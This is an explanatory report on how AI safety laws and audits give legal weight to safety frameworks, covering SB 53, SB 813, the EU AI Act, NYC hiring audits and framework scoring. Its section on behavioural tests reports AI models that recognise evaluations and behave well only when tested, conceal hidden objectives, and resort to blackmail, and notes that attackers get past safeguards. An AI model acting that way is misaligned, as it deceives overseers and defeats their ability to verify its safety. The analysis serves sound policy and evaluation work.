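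Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this claim and that published North Sea data did not support it. He had helped develop the offshore regime as an HSE official, so he was defending his own work, but the objection is fair. Offshore drilling might be more dangerous than other work under any regulatory system. He also thought she relied too heavily on the Nimrod case, which he regarded as a seriously flawed use of the method.

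Wilkinson and Leveson disagree less about confirmation bias than they seem to. Wilkinson accepts that it is a danger and says this is why Britain and Australia have regulators challenge each safety case rigorously. He objects that Leveson neglects the regulator's role. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is less hopeful and cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. If so, much depends on whether the regulator has enough skilled staff to find what the company missed.

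In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson observed that civil aviation used prescriptive regulation and had one of the best accident records. She asked advocates of safety cases for comparative evidence. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why confirmation bias did not then affect the civil aviation engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf. Three years later, the FAA certified the 737 MAX with the help of such engineers. The aircraft's crashes show that prescriptive rules do not remove the problem, although one aircraft is little evidence of how well delegation usually works.

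Wilkinson adds that detailed rules suit some industries better than others. Leveson had pointed to the US Navy's nuclear submarines, but these belong to a few similar classes and one organisation runs them. Offshore installations vary widely in design, and many companies operate them, so one set of rules could not cover every hazard. Coglianese and Lazer favoured management-based regulation under this same condition.

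Both sides concede that rigorous evidence is scarce. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review for HSE that found "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, but mixed views about their effect on safety culture. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also argue that most safety activities are unproven. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who would replace safety cases with another unproven method, but it gives a regulator no reason to trust a particular safety case.

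Outsiders can rarely check a safety case themselves. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, the law professor Rena Steinzor opposed bringing the British system to the United States partly because offshore safety cases are strictly confidential. Company officials and regulators may see the whole document, but workers' representatives may see it only in limited circumstances. An engineer at another company, or a worker's family, therefore has to trust that HSE read it closely.

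## How much legal weight do AI laws give to safety documents?

Under American state laws, an AI developer may have to publish and follow its safety framework, or may be able to use it in court. But the states have not given their officials a power like that of Britain's offshore regulator, which could keep an installation closed by refusing its safety case. The table lists the laws roughly in order of how much protection a document gives a company, from least to most.

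| Law | What a safety document does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Fulfils a duty to publish a framework, which the company must follow | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit | Passed in May 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
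| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Supports a presumption of reasonable care | Replaced before it took effect |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Following an approved code helps to show compliance | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
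| Texas AI act | Forms part of a defence | In force since January 2026 |

### A duty to publish a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, engaging in serious misconduct without human oversight, or escaping control.

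The words "comply with" turn the company's promises into legal duties. If the framework promises that a model will not be released until certain tests are complete, releasing it early is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. The state's Attorney General can therefore check the company's conduct against the document. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company with these duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million.

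Following a weak framework, however, is largely enough. Suppose a company promises to withhold a model only if it can design an entirely new pathogen without human help. The company runs its tests, finds that the model cannot do this, and releases it. The model then coaches a novice through making a known toxin. The company kept its promise, and SB 53 gives the Attorney General little basis for a penalty. The act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and takes account of industry best practice, but it does not say how strict the thresholds must be. (The victims could still sue for negligence, since nothing in the framework duty makes compliance a defence.)

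The act also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company that promises 200 hours of expert testing and does 150 has plainly broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate testing" may do 20 hours and be hard to fault. Companies can weaken their frameworks without permission as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days, although the publicity may deter some from doing so.

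SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A statement based on a sincere belief, like that of the Nimrod's engineers, would therefore be exempt only if the statement was also reasonable.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it may do in a system card. It must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it need not use any. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore eventually compare the two versions, while the public has to rely on the redacted one.

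Before SB 53 passed, legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the audits would have checked whether each large developer followed its own protocol, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. Without these audits, the state depends more on whistleblowers and its own investigations.

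The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An official could have used that rule against a company whose framework was flawless on paper but inadequate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace the prohibition with duties modelled on SB 53. New York also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A specialist office may notice a weak framework sooner than a busy prosecutor would, but it will have less power to act on it than the original version would have provided.

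Illinois's SB 315 largely mirrors California's SB 53 but restores the audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must include any material deviations from the law's requirements and a detailed assessment of internal controls. The auditor must also consider whether the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for those controls. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

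An Illinois auditor could discover that a company never ran the tests it promised, which is an improvement on reading the framework alone. But if the company with the extreme pathogen threshold had run its tests properly, the auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have licensed auditors assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, in addition to whether the developer follows it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft in June 2026, and it has no legal force.

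President Trump signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no official can enforce it. At most, a company that broke these promises while publicly claiming to keep them might be charged with deception, as Facebook was over its privacy promises.

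### How SB 813 changed from a liability shield into a rule of evidence

California legislators spent 18 months deciding how much legal weight to give an outside check on an AI system. In its original 2025 form, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence, so it could have won even if it had been careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

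The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical company that buys a certified application for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee's staff also pointed out that the liability shield gave companies a reason not to study the dangers of a certified product, because knowing about them might later make the harm look intentional.

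Critics of the certification bill expected it to encourage a "check-the-box" approach to safety and thought that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, believed that only a handful of bodies, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. Certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. The Attorney General could have revoked a certifier's designation, but this would not have compensated anyone already injured.

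Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could revise their standards as the technology developed, and legal clarity would encourage companies to take part. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that a company could already tell a court that it had met a good industry standard. The shield would therefore matter most when the standard was poor. This is a strong objection, but it does not address the supporters' worry that few companies would volunteer for certification without a reward.

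McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the revised bill, in which the presumption protected only the developer of a certified model, not companies that merely used the model. The injured person could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary.

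This benefit was small. An injured person who sues for negligence normally has to prove a lack of care anyway, so a presumption that contrary evidence can defeat adds little to that burden. The presumption could still have mattered when the plaintiff could not get the developer's records.

McNerney removed the presumption when rewriting the bill in January 2026, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Under the rewritten bill, a new state commission would instead designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to certify models. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability shield among the new provisions. It quotes TechNet, an industry group, complaining that the bill lacked "clear incentives". Fathom had originally offered the shield to provide roughly that kind of incentive.

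By that summer, the commission's main task was to write two sets of standards. The lower set would cover compliance with state law. The higher set would identify systems that went well beyond compliance and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the idea of a standing body that could update the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and all the other sectors that use AI.

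Amendments agreed at a hearing on 1 July added a clause about lawsuits. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards but kept the clause. The Senate approved the amended bill by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that in a suit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

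The act does not require any developer to have an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

### What the evidence clause changes

A judge would probably have found a competent audit relevant even without the new clause. The clause mainly settles that question in advance and rules out the old affirmative defence, so a developer cannot end a lawsuit just by producing an audit report. It also refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the result was favourable, so either side may be able to use it. If the auditor warned about a fault and the developer ignored it, the report could help the injured person more than the developer.

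But the clause does not tell judges how much weight to give an audit or require them to ask what the auditor examined. In the employment cases that Krieger and colleagues studied, judges often relied on an employer's procedures without testing them, although no statute had told them to treat the procedures as conclusive. The same could happen under SB 813. The words "not conclusive" allow a judge to examine whether an audit was adequate, but a judge who doesn't do so has not obviously broken the rule.

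The Business Software Alliance objected for a different reason. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent to McNerney the day after the August amendments, it argued that nobody could tell which standards would count as "identified". The act directs California's Government Operations Agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify them, but it sets no formal procedure for adopting one. A court may have to decide which standards count.

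The alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also predicted that companies would buy audits to protect themselves in court, making a voluntary practice effectively compulsory. It wanted the act to state that not having an audit could not by itself prove negligence. Under the act, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, which answers part of this concern. But the act does not directly address a plaintiff's argument that a careful company would have hired an auditor.

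The prediction about defensive audits already looks plausible. A law firm's guide on Mondaq (2026) advises developers to decide whether to have a voluntary audit and to document that decision, because an audit may offer "some protection" in a lawsuit. It also tells investors to ask further questions when a company has no audit record. The guide concedes that the exact meaning of the clause is unclear. Personnel journals gave employers similar advice about grievance procedures before courts had generally accepted such procedures as a defence. If enough companies follow the guide's advice, audits could become the normal sign of care before any judge has decided what a good audit involves.

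### What a covered AI audit examines

The companion act, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029, although an executive order has since moved the registry to an earlier date. Registered auditors must describe their methods, and the public will be able to report misconduct. The state will publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

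According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered AI audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. For a developer subject to SB 53, an auditor might check whether the company had published its framework, run the promised tests and assigned someone to respond to incidents, but would not necessarily have to determine how dangerous the model is.

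SB 813 uses the same definition. Before the July hearing, the bill allowed an audit to verify that the AI system itself complied with the law, or to assess the system against the higher safety standard. An IVO had to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. Under the enacted version, an IVO needs proven expertise in assessing risk and choosing ways to measure it, but the audits the two acts define are audits of controls. The clause about lawsuits refers simply to "an audit", so a direct test of a model might also count if the agency identifies a suitable standard for it.

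AB 1405 requires more candour than the assessments of Facebook's privacy programme offered. An auditor must report any deficiencies, whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, and any material gaps in the access or evidence available. A judge who reads the report can see what the auditor could not check. However, the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. A developer could keep a damaging report private unless a court or another law forced disclosure.

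Auditors may not examine their own work or have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. No one may take part in an audit if they had significant responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. The company can still choose and pay its auditor, as PIP did, although SB 813 forbids an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final act only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

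The Business Software Alliance thought the tests for becoming an IVO were too loose. SB 813 does not require minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an auditor's methods. The agency could add these requirements when it writes its criteria. Otherwise, a court may treat a state designation as proof of an auditor's competence even though the state had not properly tested it.

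### Presumptions in Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024, aimed at systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers and the businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act created a rebuttable presumption that they had taken such care if they met its specific requirements. For a business using AI, these included a risk management programme, impact assessments and notices to the people affected.

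To earn the presumption, a business needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of recognised guidance, such as the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and of the business's size and the system's use. The Attorney General, who alone could enforce the act, could demand the documents and check them. A business that followed a weak programme of its own design should therefore not have earned the presumption, and the Attorney General could have rebutted it even for a business that had.

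No court tested how strictly this would work. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law taking effect in January 2027. The new law relies more on notifying people of automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. It drops the general duty of care and therefore the presumption. The change spares companies some paperwork but also removes a duty that an official could have used to question a well-documented system.

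The European Union's AI Act uses a method that the EU has long applied to products such as toys and machinery. Legislators set broad requirements, and European standards bodies translate them into detailed technical standards, known as harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a system that meets a standard for record-keeping is not presumed to meet the requirements for accuracy.

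The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products, have been postponed until December 2027 or August 2028, partly because of delays in writing the standards. Many providers will assess their own systems for conformity. National authorities can then examine a provider's documents and data, and in some circumstances its source code. They can also require changes to a system that complies with the act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so complete documentation does not guarantee that a company can keep selling a dangerous product.

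The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as those to public health and safety. Until a harmonised standard exists, these providers may use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report to the European Commission's AI Office on each model.

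Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, signing may still earn a company some trust, because the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments.

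The Commission can look beyond the documents. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it requests is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

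The company whose framework considered only entirely new pathogens would be in much more trouble here than in California. The Commission could test whether the company's model helps a novice make a known toxin and, if it does, conclude that the company had not properly assessed or mitigated the risk. It would not need to show that the company had broken a promise. As with Britain's offshore regime, much depends on whether the Commission has enough skilled staff.

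### Texas's conditional defence

Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Only the Attorney General can enforce these rules. The act's strongest protection for companies applies after a violation. A defendant may escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

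A certificate alone is therefore not enough, because the company must also have found the violation. This gives managers a reason to look for problems, which the first version of SB 813 discouraged them from doing. Other routes to the defence, such as discovering a violation through adversarial testing, do not depend on a framework.

The framework must also be nationally or internationally recognised, so a company cannot rely on one it wrote for itself. But NIST designed its guidance to be voluntary and adaptable. Its generative AI profile suggests more than 200 actions, and organisations choose those that suit their circumstances. The profile has no pass mark, so a court will have to decide what "substantially" means, though lawyers and consultants will probably offer their own interpretations first.

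The Attorney General can look beyond the documents by demanding information about a system's purpose, training data, performance measures and known limitations. But the company gets 60 days to correct a violation before the Attorney General can sue. To avoid a lawsuit, it must state in writing that it has fixed the problem, provide supporting documents, and make any necessary changes to its internal policies.

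The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, without requiring any safety document in return. This presumption may matter less than it sounds, because most of the act's prohibitions concern the defendant's intent. An official will find it hard to prove that a developer meant to cause harm, even if the developer's safety framework is worthless.

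## How closely do AI audits and safety frameworks track the systems they describe?

Most laws on AI safety documents are too new to show what companies will write under them. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, has a longer record, having taken effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

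### What a New York bias audit calculates

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the city agency that enforces the law, requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. Dividing it by the rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women:

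selection rate for men = 50 / 100 = 0.5

selection rate for women = 40 / 100 = 0.4

impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure, although a federal agency or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the figure against it.

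The calculation depends on applicants stating their sex and race, and many do not. Suppose the tool in the example had also rejected 25 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 25 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 / 125, or 0.32, and the impact ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find by early November 2024 and concluded that, after allowing for missing data, the tools could often breach the four-fifths rule.

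They also criticise the audits for using measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools. When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would learn little from this, because women could score above the median as often as men and still be scarce in the top tenth. Some audits relied on test data instead of real applicants' records.

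### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

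The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. We therefore cannot conclude that about 95 per cent of these employers broke the law.

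Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer may not use an automated tool that the law covers, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report where the students could not find it, or may have chosen not to publish an unfavourable audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed what it did without producing any document.

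The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many tools, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad results, since the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. But the auditors were drawing on their experience rather than a count, and the employer that removed its report may have stopped using the tool.

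The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also found one problem in a review of 32 published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

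Both reviewers had the same documents, so lack of access cannot explain the department's poor result. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews could reveal how much weight recruiters give to a tool's score. Whether the law applies depends on that weight, and no published audit shows it.

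Employers can decide what a vague law covers, but Edelman's legal endogeneity also requires officials to adopt their interpretation. The Comptroller's findings suggest neglect more than agreement, because the department seldom got far enough to accept or reject an employer's view of the law.

### How researchers scored frontier safety frameworks

A New York auditor has a prescribed formula, but the developer of a frontier model writes its own safety framework and then judges whether it has met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of these frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

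The researchers used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a chemical weapon. On each criterion, a framework scored from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher proposed each score, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

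Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and the Emirati company G42 with 24. The Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. They also calculated the score a company would get by copying the best treatment of each criterion from any of the 12 companies.

| Part of the framework | Highest score | Median score | Best parts combined |
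|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, such as with security and safeguards | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance suggests that most companies could improve by adopting existing practices. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined score is low, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to measure some of these dangers. The median score for measures against a model escaping human control was 6 per cent.

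Other gaps make the frameworks hard to enforce. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### What a score for a text can show

Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework describes a process, without judging how good the process is. A framework that covered only entirely new pathogens could therefore still score well for having a clear threshold.

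The scores rate what a company writes about its safety measures, which can differ from what it does. Elon Musk's company xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A score can also understate what a company does. Amazon scored 74 per cent for its security measures after describing them in nearly three pages, while xAI scored zero because it said only that it had "appropriate" ones. Amazon's security may well be better, but a company's lawyers may have advised it not to describe everything it does.

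Rankings also change with what the assessor counts. AI Lab Watch, which considers much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent but gave Meta 21, because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release.

The scores are most useful for deciding what to ask a company next. For example, a zero for internal audit is a good reason to ask who checks that staff follow the framework. A high score is weak evidence of safety, because the researchers have to assume that better frameworks reduce risk. Diversity training and complaint procedures also looked like good practice, but Kalev and Dobbin cast doubt on them by comparing them with what happened to employees.

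### What behavioural tests leave out

Most of a safety framework's promises depend on tests. A developer that has promised to add safeguards if a model becomes dangerous needs a way to tell when that has happened. Developers mainly use behavioural evaluations, in which people or software give the model tasks, or try to provoke harmful behaviour, and record what it does.

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can plainly do it. A good result proves less. Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. A model that wrongly complied with 0.3 per cent of such requests would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing:

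(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

The evaluators therefore cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 harmful answers to ten million similar requests. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers look for requests that the evaluators did not think of, and they can try again. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past models' safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7 per cent, and a developer that tested single attempts could truthfully report that its safeguards stopped about 93 per cent of attacks.

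More testing reduces these errors, but it helps much less if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model which conceals an objective throughout its evaluation leaves the same record as a model with nothing to conceal. They cite experiments in which models from several developers could distinguish tests from real use, and resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions or situation.

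Say an evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would fail the test half the time, and a model without one would always pass, then a pass lowers the probability to:

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6 per cent

If the model with the objective recognises the test and behaves well every time, a pass leaves the probability at 5 per cent, but the test can still be listed as passed in the system card.

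Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular ability, but they object to using them as proof that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden objective. To establish absence, they want evaluators to also examine the model's internals. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes detected between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

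Despite the probes' impressive results, their false alarms would outnumber their correct ones by about ten to one if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive. The probes also needed access to the model's internals, which current laws do not give independent evaluators. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without making it honest, and that research on models' internals is not yet mature enough to settle such questions. They therefore propose a voluntary trial that combines several methods, with the evaluator publishing the result even if it is unfavourable.

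The paper's account of the law is less convincing. It says governments now demand proof that models have no hidden objectives, but SB 53, one of its main examples, chiefly requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and be truthful about it. It also says SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in an earlier, vetoed bill, but SB 53 has penalties of its own. Only four of the paper's 21 laws and policies were checked against the original text. The argument works better as a warning against treating a clean test report as proof of safety.

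Defenders of behavioural tests reply that aviation and medicine also rely on testing and arguments from probability. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand aircraft failures better than AI failures, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. That is true, but Boeing's mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react shows that testing can miss an important failure in aviation too.

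Developers have partly addressed the problem of inconclusive tests by treating them as a reason for caution. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A framework that leads a company to do this deserves more trust than one that requires proof of danger first, because the extra safeguards cost money and can annoy customers.

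Hidden objectives are harder to handle in this way because any capable model might have one. A developer can limit what all its models can do, whatever their objectives, for instance by giving a model a way to refer a conflict to a human. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such controls substantially reduced blackmail. A regulator can check whether the controls exist and try to defeat them, which is easier than determining a model's objectives.

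### Who interprets and revises a framework

Developers can also change the commitments they are judged by. In a draft safety framework from February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, published that August, said only that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. It also removed the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

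Google DeepMind made similar changes in 2025. Its framework had described one danger as a model that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress seen in 2020–24. The new version dropped the figure and the dates. It also allowed the company, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model would add to that from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. They accept that a company may simplify its public document while improving its practice, but an outsider cannot tell whether this has happened.

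One dispute over OpenAI's framework was about how to interpret text that had not changed. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards to prevent it from acting against its developer's intentions. The group read the framework as requiring those safeguards for a High-capability model.

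OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

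OpenAI relies on its own judgement about both what the framework means and how independently the model can work. This resembles legal endogeneity, because the regulated company is defining its own legal duty. But in Edelman's theory, employers' ideas enter the law gradually as judges come to accept them, whereas SB 53 gave companies' documents legal force from the start. The case would fit the theory if the Attorney General or a court accepted OpenAI's reading without testing it, and other developers then copied the condition into their own frameworks. A later clarification should not settle what the framework originally required, so an investigator could instead ask how an ordinary reader would have understood it on the day of the release. The investigator could also examine the company's evidence about the model's independence.

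Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that same month. The previous version committed the company to pausing training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its reasons at length, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

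There is a reasonable case for the change. A pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals continue, and a promise that a company does not expect to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But the new condition makes Anthropic's caution depend on its own view of its competitors. It is also least likely to produce a pause when the race is close, which is when the company will be under most pressure to compromise on safety.

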